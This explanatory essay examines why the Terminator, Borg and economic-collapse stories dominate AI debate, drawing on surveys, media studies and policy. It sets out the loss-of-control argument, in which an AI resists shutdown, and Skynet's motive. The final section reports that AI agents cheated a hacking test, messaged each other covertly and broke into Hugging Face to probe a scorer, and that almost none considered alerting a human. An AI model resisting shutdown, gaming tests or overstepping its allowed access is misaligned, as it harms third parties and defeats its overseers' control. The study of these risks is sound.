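# Worst-case stories about AI: why the Terminator, the Borg and economic collapse recur, and what they leave out

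## Which worst cases do people reach for when they talk about AI?

Public arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use the same few stories. In one, machines turn on the people who built them. In another, humans merge with machines and lose their individuality. In a third, machines do the work, and the economy that supported everyone else collapses. People who fear AI use these stories to explain their fears, and people who think those fears are exaggerated cite the same stories as examples. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for instance, gives much the same list (an armed AI that wipes out humanity, humans who become cyborgs, humans who become obsolete) while arguing that people overestimate AI's risks.

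A blog essay from October 2024, *Bad Robot* (2024), has all three stories side by side. Its author calls them the three worst-case scenarios for the future of AI:

- The "Terminator Scenario". Armies build autonomous weapons and robots. The machines become self-aware, decide that humans are a threat to them or to the world, and attack their makers with superior strength and speed.
- The "Borg Scenario". People connect their brains to machines through implants until their thoughts run together into one collective mind. The network enforces conformity, private thought disappears, and whoever controls the network controls everyone on it.
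- The "Autonomous Economy Scenario". Firms replace workers faster than new jobs appear, so consumer demand collapses, tax revenue shrinks and safety nets fail. Unrest, authoritarian rule and wars over resources follow, and a few owners end up living apart from a permanent underclass.

The essay is typical of its genre and has had no particular influence. *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2019), a series on the technology news site TNW, covers popular AI doomsday scenarios, and its first article opens by remarking that nobody can discuss killer robots without bringing up the Terminator. For Smithsonian Magazine, a novelist interviewed more than a dozen futurists, philosophers and scientists before writing five scenarios for 2065. The genre is older than the Terminator or the Borg. Oxford University Press's blog (2018) collects newspaper reactions to the first computers of the 1940s,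 when the mathematician Alan Turing was designing one. Journalists were already writing that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products" and that thinking machines would make many essential workers redundant.

*The Terminator*, a 1984 film with several sequels, is about Skynet, a military defence network that becomes self-aware and sets out to exterminate humanity. Skynet sends the T-800, a humanoid killing machine, after its targets. In *The automaton chronicles* (2018), Cave and Dihal, who study stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, trace the plot to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and whose robots destroy their creators. They regard rebellion as the most potent of all AI fears.

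The Borg first appeared in 1989, in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. They are alien cyborgs who share a hive mind, the Collective. They capture members of other species, inject them with microscopic machines, fit them with implants and add them to the Collective, a process they call assimilation. Their catchphrase is "resistance is futile". In the series, the Borg are invaders that humans did not create. The essay *Bad Robot* keeps the Collective but replaces the invasion with people who wire themselves up.

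The third story has no film behind it, and "economic collapse" is a general name for a general plot.

### Archetypes, scenarios and forecasts

The Terminator, the Borg and economic collapse are archetypes, stock stories about the future so familiar that the name alone brings the plot to mind. Sometimes a picture is enough. According to *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), British tabloids frequently print the T-800, the robot from the *Terminator* films, next to quite harmless news about AI. People can also use an archetype without meaning it as a warning. The philosopher David Gunkel, in an article discussed on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), argues that people are already Borg because technology and culture have blurred the line between human and machine, and that this may be less of a threat than the *Star Trek* writers assumed.

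A worst case is the most harmful outcome that a speaker treats as possible, even if it is unlikely. The economic part of *Bad Robot* starts with an ordinary concern, that automation might bring mass unemployment, especially if new kinds of work cannot keep pace. It then gives a "worst-case version" in nine steps, in which new work does not keep pace, governments cannot raise the money to help, and each later remedy also fails.

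A scenario describes one way events could unfold, without claiming that they will. A forecast claims that something will happen, with a stated or implied probability. The same words can be either. In the second of those nine steps, most people lose their purchasing power, demand collapses and businesses fail. The author writes it in the present tense: "The global economy enters a period of extreme recession". Someone who has just read the introduction to the list, where the author promises to show how the crisis "could unfold", takes the paragraph as a scenario and can sensibly ask whether each step follows from the one before and what might interrupt the sequence. Someone who sees the paragraph alone, perhaps as a screenshot, will probably think it predicts a depression and want to know when it will come and how likely it is. The paragraph gives neither a date nor a probability. To turn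 it into a usable forecast, the author would have to commit to something like a 10 percent chance that American unemployment passes 25 percent before 2040. A reader could then compare that number with other people's numbers, and check how accurate such forecasts are over many claims.

Opinion polls often ask people what they expect to happen. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, a report on a survey by King's College London, one in five members of the British public think that AI will lead to civil unrest. Civil unrest is also step four in *Bad Robot*, but as part of a possible story, with no estimate of how probable it is.

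Forecasts are one of the main things people disagree about when they discuss AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down guests' opinions about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, into five kinds of premises: facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) and on jobs, the guests differed mainly in their causal beliefs and forecasts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether humanity could recover from a failure. One host chose all the guests, so the pattern may not hold for the wider public. If it does,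 a vivid story with no probability attached does little to resolve disagreements like theirs.

The last term, framing, means presenting an issue so that some features stand out and others recede. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three framings of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, presents AI as a possible cause of human extinction and calls for strict limits. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen presents it as an engine of growth that nobody should hold back. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) rejects both pictures. Archetypes also frame an issue. Calling a weapons system a Terminator draws attention to the machine and away from the government that bought it.

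### Four hopes and four fears

The stories in *Bad Robot* are one blogger's selection. For a broader map, Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted what they found into four pairs. Each pair consists of a hope and a fear that grows out of it:

- Immortality and inhumanity. AI might help people live much longer, perhaps forever, but in pursuing this a person might become more machine than human and lose their identity.
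- Ease and obsolescence. Machines free people from drudgery, and then put them out of work.
- Gratification and alienation. Machines satisfy every desire, including the desire for company, and people come to prefer machines to each other.
- Dominance and uprising. AI gives its owners power over their enemies, and then the power turns on the owners.

Cave and Dihal argue that control separates the good half of a pair from the bad half. A separate analysis of a database of film subtitles supports them, finding that control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in films about AI. The Royal Society cites this analysis in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, its report on four expert workshops in 2017 and 2018.

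Cave and colleagues also asked 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about each of the eight ideas separately, in random order. The description of gratification, which said AI "might become the perfect friend", was meant to be entirely pleasant. Yet 30 percent of respondents were concerned about it and only 11 percent were excited, which suggests that many of them recognized the fear that accompanies this hope without being prompted. The framework comes from English-language Western stories, and that reaction may be local too. The researchers note that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend.

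The Terminator fits fairly easily with the fear of uprising, the Borg with inhumanity, and economic collapse with obsolescence. The Borg and economic collapse go further than the fears they match. A single person with too many implants could become inhuman, but the Borg also merge everyone into one mind. Obsolescence means losing one's job or usefulness, while economic collapse also involves a chain of failures in demand, tax revenue and public order. Somebody could accept that people will become obsolete without believing that collapse will follow.

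That leaves alienation. Writers have told stories about it, but none is as famous. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), a young man falls in love with a woman who turns out to be an automaton, and in the film *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. Neither title has become shorthand for a kind of future the way "Terminator" has.

Some people have heard of the fear of alienation, even though it lacks a famous title. When Cave and colleagues asked respondents which ideas they had come across in the media or in conversation, 55 percent picked obsolescence, 44 percent uprising, 20 percent alienation and 13 percent inhumanity. Alienation was therefore better known than inhumanity, despite the Borg. These figures are rough because of how the questions were worded. The researchers admit that their description of obsolescence also mentioned relationships and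 socialising, so some respondents who recognised alienation may have picked obsolescence instead. Their description of uprising was mild, mentioning only that computers might become "more powerful than us" and not that they might kill anyone. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the chatbots that have since made conversation with a machine common, so the figure for alienation would quite possibly be higher today. Koçak and colleagues chose existential risk, jobs and human relationships as the three AI debates to examine closely, and the last of these is much closer to alienation than to a hive mind.

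Most people may not think of the films first. Of the 622 respondents who described AI in their own words for Cave and colleagues, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned any fiction, including two who named *The Terminator* and two who named *Star Trek*. However, the researchers asked how they would explain AI to a friend, and respondents might have named more films if asked about their fears.

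### How the three stories differ

The archetypes all end badly, but they differ in who causes the harm, how fast it comes and whether anyone intends it.

| Story | Who causes the harm | How fast | Whether anyone intends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminator | The machines | Almost at once, after the machines become self-aware | Yes, in the film |
| Borg, in *Star Trek* | Alien conquerors | Moments or hours for each victim | Yes |
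| Borg, in *Bad Robot* | People who connect themselves, and whoever runs the network | Gradually, as the implants spread | Not necessarily at the start |
| Economic collapse | Many firms, each cutting its own costs | Over years or decades | No |

Whether the machines in the Terminator story mean harm is less settled than the film suggests. *Bad Robot* gives two versions. In the first, the machines judge humans to be a threat and attack them. In the second, an AI misreads its instructions and sacrifices human lives for efficiency, without hostility. TNW prefers the second version even for the films, and explains that the robots are bent on destroying humanity "because we accidentally told them to". A speaker who says only "Terminator" has not chosen between the two versions, and which one is closer to the loss of control that AI researchers worry about is a separate question.

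The Borg story is about conquest, so it has an enemy and a date when the invasion happens. Neither exists if a population adopts brain implants one person at a time, and each person may have a good reason for getting one. The *Star Trek* writers had a related problem with the Borg Collective, which originally had no leader. They gave it a queen in the 1996 film *First Contact* because they found that the heroes needed someone to interact with besides mindless drones.

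Nobody could easily play that part in the economic story. The blogger includes some villains, such as corporations that exploit tax loopholes and regimes that use AI to suppress dissent, but they arrive late and take advantage of a collapse they did not plan. The collapse starts when many firms separately decide to replace employees with machines that need no wages or rest. Each decision makes sense for the firm that makes it, and there is no single act that a regulator could forbid or an army could repel. The remedies that governments try in the essay, including universal basic income, deal with what happens to people after they lose their jobs, and they fail because too few people are still earning wages to tax.

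## Why are these stories chosen over others?

Film-makers have practical reasons to prefer stories about killer robots to stories about firms cutting costs. Experts discussed two of them at workshops held by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Film and television need characters with bodies, and the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to give it a human form. Stories also need conflict, and little happens in a perfect world, so writers can hold an audience more easily with a disaster than with a utopia.

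The Terminator has an enemy, a body and an event that a camera can show. Skynet would be dull to look at, but the T-800 gives an actor a part and the heroes something to run from. The Borg have visible implants, and the moment of assimilation can be filmed as a scene. An economic collapse is harder to film because it mostly happens in offices, one decision at a time, and much of it would first show up in statistics.

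Books can portray AI without a body more easily than films can. The Royal Society's examples of bodiless AI are all prose fiction: E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent Minds govern a society. This fits the idea that AI with a body is easier to film, though the AI in the film *Her* has only a voice. But film cannot fully explain the preference for bodies, which is much older. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has attendants made of gold who look like young women. The society's report gives two further reasons. People take humans as the model for anything intelligent, including gods and angels, and they imagine machines doing human work, so they picture metal versions of the workers.

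This explanation is informed conjecture. More than 150 experts took part, but the society did not systematically review the research, and it reports no test of the explanation, such as a comparison of scripts that studios bought with those they rejected. The explanation also fits the economic story poorly. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, more people had heard that AI might make humans obsolete than that it might rise up, although obsolescence has no villain and no famous film.

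### Reusing what already exists

A story that has already succeeded is cheaper to use again. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, has complained that "movies are green-lit based on past movies", and the Royal Society's 2018 report applies her remark to the *Terminator* series, which then had a sixth film on the way. The same pressure could favour a different story, because one unconventional hit would give investors a new model to copy. Streaming services such as Netflix have also made it easier for small productions to find an audience.

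Editors who need advertising income and have little time choose pictures that readers will recognise, and they take them from a small stock. In Britain, according to the Royal Society, many print and online outlets chose the Terminator to illustrate discussions of AI safety. Even people who find the Terminator silly have a reason to mention it. The society suggests that AI researchers can open with a familiar story, explain why it is implausible, and then describe what the technology can do. This probably helps the audience, but it also repeats the story. Repetition may make an outcome seem likelier as well as more familiar, through what psychologists call the availability heuristic.

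Japan is the usual counterexample. Fictional AI there generally has a body too, but it is more often a friend or a tool. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly hero of a manga series that ran from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin-28, from a 1956 manga, is a giant machine that acts only by remote control. According to the Royal Society, people in Japan most often picture an intelligent machine as Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. If that is right, the need for a body and the need for conflict are not enough to produce a hostile robot, since a popular series can make the robot its hero and draw the conflict from another source.

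However, the evidence for the contrast with Japan is thin. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), a press notice, presents it as a question raised in the review. The report itself mentions Japan only in a list of subjects for further research, which names a few characters but does not count films or comics. The workshops concentrated on the English-speaking West.

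### What the news covers

For decades, news coverage of AI was less gloomy than one would expect if journalists picked stories mainly for their horror. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviewed earlier research and found that most studies describe the coverage as positive overall. One of those studies used software that scores text as positive or negative, and found no negative bias in either the *New York Times*'s coverage from 1956 to 2018 or a wider sample of outlets from three months in 2017 and 2018. Other researchers found that the tone darkened slightly during the 2010s.

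These scores measure only the tone of the words. A cheerful article about a warehouse robot still counts as positive if the editor illustrates it with a picture of the Terminator. The sentiment studies and the complaints about Terminator pictures can therefore both be right.

Ryazanov and colleagues then examined how news coverage of AI changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the release. A program labelled the 49,120 sentences about AI with "semantic frames", the types of situation that words call up. For instance, in a sentence about artists who warn against AI-generated images, "warn" calls up the frame Warning, with the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. The researchers counted the frames in each period.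 To study danger more closely, two of them also read and classified 400 sentences by hand, 200 from each period.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month in the sample | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related sentences in which AI is the source of the danger (first reader, second reader) | 35%, 31% | 64%, 67.5% |
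| Danger-related sentences with a very broad or unspecified threat from AI (first reader, second reader) | 13%, 16% | 28%, 30.5% |
| Articles that mention artificial general intelligence | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

Coverage expressed more worry about AI without becoming more like *The Terminator*. The share of Warning frames tripled, and the share of the frame for risky situations nearly doubled. The frames that would fit a report of a robot uprising, those for weapons, killing, destruction and the military, showed no statistically significant change. Mentions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, did not rise as a share of the total. Much of the new worry was about fraud and abuse, and much of it referred vaguely to "AI risks" without telling a story.

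Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused all of this. Other things happened in the same months, including a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI systems. Their sample also leaves out sites that charge for access, such as the *New York Times*, and ends in May 2023.

For a longer period and more countries, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the articles that reported a harm or risk from AI, 16,312 in all, and to sort what those articles described. An article could count under several headings:

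- Societal risks appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles. Economic risks, such as job losses, account for about half of that, or 25.3 percent of all the articles.
- Legal and rights-related risks, mainly privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 percent.
- Cognitive risks, which include overreliance on AI and the loss of human contact, appeared in 14.2 percent.
- Existential risks, which include loss of control, appeared in 7.24 percent.

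GPT-4o's sorting agreed only moderately with that of the human coders across all the categories, and the researchers kept just the six categories that it detected reasonably well. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from downloading about three quarters of the articles they tried to get. Still, economic risks outnumber existential ones by more than three to one, so such errors would probably not reverse the order. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), another study of several countries, found that coverage differed significantly between countries for every category of risk except privacy and security.

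News coverage may therefore explain the fear of obsolescence, which the needs of a plot cannot explain. People seem to know the Terminator from films and pictures, but they could easily have learned about obsolescence from ordinary reporting on jobs, which needs no villain. This remains a guess, because nobody has traced individual people's fears back to either source. None of these studies has a category for hive minds, so they don't explain why the Borg recurs.

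### Religious and modern stories of the end

Some writers look for the explanation in much older habits of thought. Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, argues that warnings about AI follow the plot of millenarian religion, the belief that a catastrophe will sweep away the present world and bring in a perfect one. Thelot divides the plot into six stages and finds each of them in talk about AI:

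1. The present world is in a bad state. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are flawed.
2. A prophet announces what is coming, which in this case is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.
3. A time of trials follows, as people lose their jobs and society is upended.
4. Humanity's survival is at stake, because the superintelligence may not share human values.
5. A higher power steps in. Here it is the researcher who works out how to make the AI safe.
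6. Utopia begins, with abundance for all and minds that live on in a digital world.

This would explain why the three archetypes so often appear together. Economic upheaval is the third stage, and the machine that turns on its makers is the fourth. The merging with machines that makes the Borg frightening resembles the sixth, although Thelot's believers look forward to it. The stories in *Bad Robot* fit this sequence less well because they end in disaster, without rescue or paradise.

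Thelot also concludes that, because of these similarities, the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as a sign of old anxieties, but this does not follow. One of Thelot's secular examples of the plot is an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Astronomers who had really found such an asteroid would also issue a warning, describe the damage and ask for a rescue, so their account would have the same plot. The resemblance may help explain why an audience finds a story satisfying, but it is not evidence of whether the threat is real.

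The magazine Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) rejects the religious comparison, at least as the main explanation. It points out that millenarian believers expected Christ to transform the world into a permanent utopia, while modern people expect technology to destroy it. According to the essay, there was no popular fear of technological doom when the Industrial Revolution began in the 1770s, or when trains and electric light changed city life a century later. Intellectuals in the later period did worry that coal would run out and end industrial civilisation, but the public took little notice. The fear took hold just after the First World War, when writers everywhere began to predict that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Later fears focused in turn on nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI.

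Stories about a creature that turns on its maker are older than the First World War, and the Royal Society treats Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model for them. Čapek's *R.U.R.*, an early version of the Terminator plot, dates from 1920, so the timing fits a link to the war quite well. The war may have made the public ready to take an existing plot as a prediction.

A taste for doom would explain why some technological apocalypse is always in circulation, but not why the current one involves robots. A list of failed predictions does not show that the next one will fail. The essayist accepts that people should judge each prediction separately, on its own reasoning. Some of the earlier fears led to action. Fear of modern weapons, for example, helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty that limited the building of warships. The list also could not include a prediction that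 had come true in full, because nobody would be left to add it.

### Does the AI industry promote the story?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Journalists gave both men a great deal of attention, but the science writer Philip Ball complained in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026) that few had asked where the idea came from. Ball argues that the AI industry imposed it, by drawing on the long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding. The claim that a product could end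 the world supports this myth because it makes the people who build it seem exceptionally clever.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, note that some scholars regard talk of uncontrollable AI as a political manoeuvre by people who want to speed up technology or enhance human beings. There is also some evidence that industry figures are prominent in news about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, sentences about AI in the news referred more often to leaders, many of them company executives. But the study did not examine what those people said about the danger.

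But many of those who give the warning have nothing to gain from the companies, or gave something up to speak. Ball himself names most of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, seven years before Anthropic existed, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned about AI regularly. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky run MIRI, which wants governments to halt or strictly limit the work the companies hope to profit from. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his AI research, left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers, and Coxon also left his job.

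The reply does not apply to everyone. Anthropic still pays Hubinger's salary. The notable signatories that Bareis and colleagues list for two public warnings in 2023 include Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but also Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company. People outside the companies can have other interests, such as selling books or attracting donors to a nonprofit.

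The charge that companies invented the extinction story to sell their products fails, because the story is older than the companies and some of its firmest believers want to shut them down. But Ball also argues that people in the industry have come to believe their own myth, and that reporters defer to them because they build the technology. The reply is less effective against this argument, because someone can resign on principle and still owe both the idea and the audience to years in the industry. The argument is also harder to test. A test would have to compare coverage of warnings from company researchers with coverage of the same warnings from outsiders, which the content analyses did not do. Their data also end in 2023 and 2024, well before Coxon's resignation.

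A speaker's motive is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Companies that benefit from a frightening story could still be right, and sincere people who resign can be wrong.

### How pictures of the future enter government

Governments also select stories. Scholars who study this use the term "sociotechnical imaginary", which Sheila Jasanoff defined as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. Unlike an archetype, which can exist only in films, an imaginary needs institutions, such as ministries, funders or companies, that plan and spend money as if they expected that future. Jasanoff's definition concerns futures that people want, but in *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev apply it to risk, where each group's hopes also determine what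 it fears.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one founding text each from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR, looking at the future each text describes, the social order it favours, the role of science and how much choice people have. Although the three disagree about nearly everything, each presents the future as more or less fixed unless society adopts the remedy it proposes. MIRI proposes a global "off switch" for the most advanced AI, Andreessen proposes free markets, and DAIR proposes a transfer of power to marginalised communities. Andreessen also uses the archetypes against his critics, associating their worries with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* so that concerns about safety or inequality sound like a fear of film monsters.

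Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the same assumptions in policy. They connect the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into levels of risk, with critics who focus on present harms. The British government's AI Security Institute combines catastrophic risks with nearer ones such as misuse and bias. In the United States, a 2023 executive order used the computing power that goes into a model as a trigger for regulation. They read this as assuming that bigger models are more dangerous. A later order, under the next administration, was framed as removing barriers to American leadership, which is much closer to Andreessen's view.

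These are only resemblances between documents, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel. They suggest that researchers interview the people involved. Without those interviews, other explanations remain possible. For instance, officials may have chosen a computing threshold because computing power is easier to measure than danger.

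In a few cases, records partly show how warnings about AI reached politicians. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised one of the public warnings of 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis and colleagues report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning's words about extinction to the European Parliament that September. The Center also helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful AI models. The state's governor rejected it in 2024. Both times, politicians received a short statement or a legal text from a named group, and neither text mentioned robots.

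## How closely does the Terminator match the risk of losing control of AI?

The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*). Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in the journal *Science*, also lists an "irreversible loss of human control", alongside large-scale social harms and malicious uses.

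The argument that this could happen goes roughly as follows:

1. People may build AI systems that are more capable than they are, for instance at science, strategy and persuasion.
2. The goals of such a system may differ from ours. Its developers might specify the goal badly, or training might produce a goal that nobody chose.
3. Very different goals give a system the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. A system told to shorten hospital queues cannot shorten them once somebody has switched it off, and extra computing power would help it with that task as with almost any other.
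4. The system therefore has a reason to resist correction. If it is also more capable than the people trying to correct it, it may succeed.

Losing control of an AI does not require it to be conscious or angry. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* uses a common comparison to builders who kick over an ant hill on their site without hating ants.

People reject the argument at different steps. Someone who thinks that machines will not outperform humans for centuries can reject the first. Someone else might accept the first two but expect developers to notice a bad goal while they can still fix it. The third step explains why a system would have a motive, but not how it would get the means to act on it, and it applies best to a system that plans far ahead. Even if every step is right, the argument does not show that humans would go extinct, because a system that nobody could correct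 might still leave most people alive.

### Skynet's motive

The *Terminator* films explain Skynet's attack in a few lines of dialogue. In the first film, a resistance fighter says the military trusted its new defence computers "to run it all". The network then "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

In *Terminator 2*, a Terminator that the resistance has reprogrammed gives a longer account. A company's computers fly unmanned bombers with a perfect record, so Congress funds Skynet and the military hands strategic decisions over to it. Skynet learns at an accelerating rate and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia, because the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America.

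Neither account mentions hatred. In the first film, Skynet treats many more people as threats than its makers intended, which resembles a badly specified goal. The second film is closer to the argument about losing control, because Skynet attacks in response to an attempt to shut it down.

The match is still incomplete. In instrumental convergence, a system protects itself in order to achieve some other goal, and the dialogue gives no such goal for Skynet. Skynet would behave the same way if it simply wanted to live, as an animal does. The computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a clearer example. It turns against the crew when they discuss shutting it down, because it regards a shutdown as a danger to the ship's mission.

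### Should people who worry about AI accept the comparison?

Many of the best-known people who warn about AI have rejected the comparison with the Terminator. In March 2021, on the podcast *The Weeds*, Matthew Yglesias played the journalist Kelsey Piper a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the danger was real. Piper answered that AI risk does not look much like *The Terminator*, and that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject. Three years earlier, the podcaster Sam Harris had told Eliezer Yudkowsky that armies of malicious robots were a straw man, because nobody serious feared "spontaneous malevolence". Yudkowsky agreed, and complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

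In 2022 a forum writer called skluug quoted both conversations and replied that the critics had the plot wrong. Skynet acts to preserve itself, and people who remember a machine that despises humanity may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine calls humans a plague. skluug also argued that denying the likeness misleads the audience. The basic reason to worry about AI, that it may become more powerful than us and may not share our goals, is also why rogue AI makes a plausible film. A listener who is told that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then hears that machines might exterminate humanity, will wonder what the speaker is hiding.

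Yglesias took the same side in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, with one condition. Speakers should make clear that they mean the nuclear war, which Skynet starts offscreen, and not the android in a leather jacket. He thinks the film is useful because most people will never read a book like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. (He admits to having skimmed it.)

Yglesias also noticed that AI researchers who dismiss the danger dislike the film too. The BBC had quoted one of them, Edward Grefenstette of Facebook, who said that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI is "not going to happen". Yglesias concluded that worried researchers should embrace the film. That doesn't follow, because opponents may dislike a comparison either because it is effective or because it is misleading, and Grefenstette objected that this one is misleading.

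Readers of the forum post raised a better objection, that much persuasion happens before anyone has agreed to a careful discussion, when a busy person is deciding whether to listen at all. Engineers and policy officials are often sceptical already, and their jobs reward practical thinking. If the first thing they hear is the name of an action film, they may assume that the speaker got the idea from it. The post's author accepted some of this and withdrew the charge that rejecting the comparison is fundamentally dishonest. But another reader reported that mentioning the film had made the danger feel more real to people and no less plausible. These are anecdotes, and experiments are needed to find out how such stories affect audiences.

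Much of the disagreement between Piper and skluug is about which part of the film matters. Piper objected to the image the film leaves in people's minds, while skluug defended the premise behind it, and both can be right. On the narrower question of whether Skynet hates humanity, the film's dialogue supports skluug. The Terminator comparison covers only one kind of AI risk, and would be absurd for, say, a biased hiring program.

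### What the film gets wrong

The robots are the most obvious mismatch. Skynet does nearly all its killing with missiles, yet the films spend most of their running time on androids. A system that could act through computer networks, or through people it had paid or deceived, would have little need for robots. Someone who took the androids as the danger might be wrongly reassured by how clumsy today's robots are, or might wrongly think that a ban on armed robots would be enough.

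Skynet also becomes dangerous at a single moment, 2:14 in the morning on 29 August 1997. That fits the scenario Yudkowsky and Bostrom made well known, in which one system improves very quickly, but not the gradual failures across many systems that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has described. The films treat self-awareness as the trigger, but the argument that we could lose control of AI doesn't depend on it. A useful system could become uncontrollable without any event that its operators would recognise.

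The war that follows is too even. Humans ambush the machines, reprogram them and eventually threaten to win. skluug points out that there would be no film if humans had no chance, and thinks the real danger would be "worse than Terminator". An AI would have little reason to fight in the open if it could do what Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell imagined in a 2014 warning: outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop "weapons we cannot even understand".

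The human decisions behind Skynet take up only a few sentences. In those sentences, which are rather good, the military gives up control because the earlier machines worked so well. But the audience never meets the officials who voted for the money, or anyone who tested the system and had the authority to reject it. Writing in Slow Boring, Yglesias credits the series for its third film, which reveals that the heroes only delayed Skynet by destroying the research. He thinks this is because rival armed forces will keep building such systems out of fear of each other. He infers that a national ban would only give China the lead, and that the remaining option is to work out how to build a safe system. This assumes that rival governments cannot agree on limits, but MIRI wants them to do so.

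### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The incident is a useful test of the Terminator comparison because outsiders could read much of what the agents wrote during it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI.

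To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and told each to break into a target program through a specific weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

The apparent motive was to pass the test. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the targets were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents given impossible targets looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers. But they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face, largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could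 have got full marks without attacking anyone.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

- 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 were looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts.
- 66 were interested more broadly in gaining credentials or shared computing infrastructure.
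- 21 were trying to help other agents.

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

In their written reasoning, the agents often described the attack as outside the task, and sometimes as unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. A third wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

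| | *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent motive | Survival | A passing score |
| Attackers | One system | About 700 agents, nearly all from two models |
| Response to shutdown | Nuclear war | No organised resistance; some agents ended their own runs to help others |
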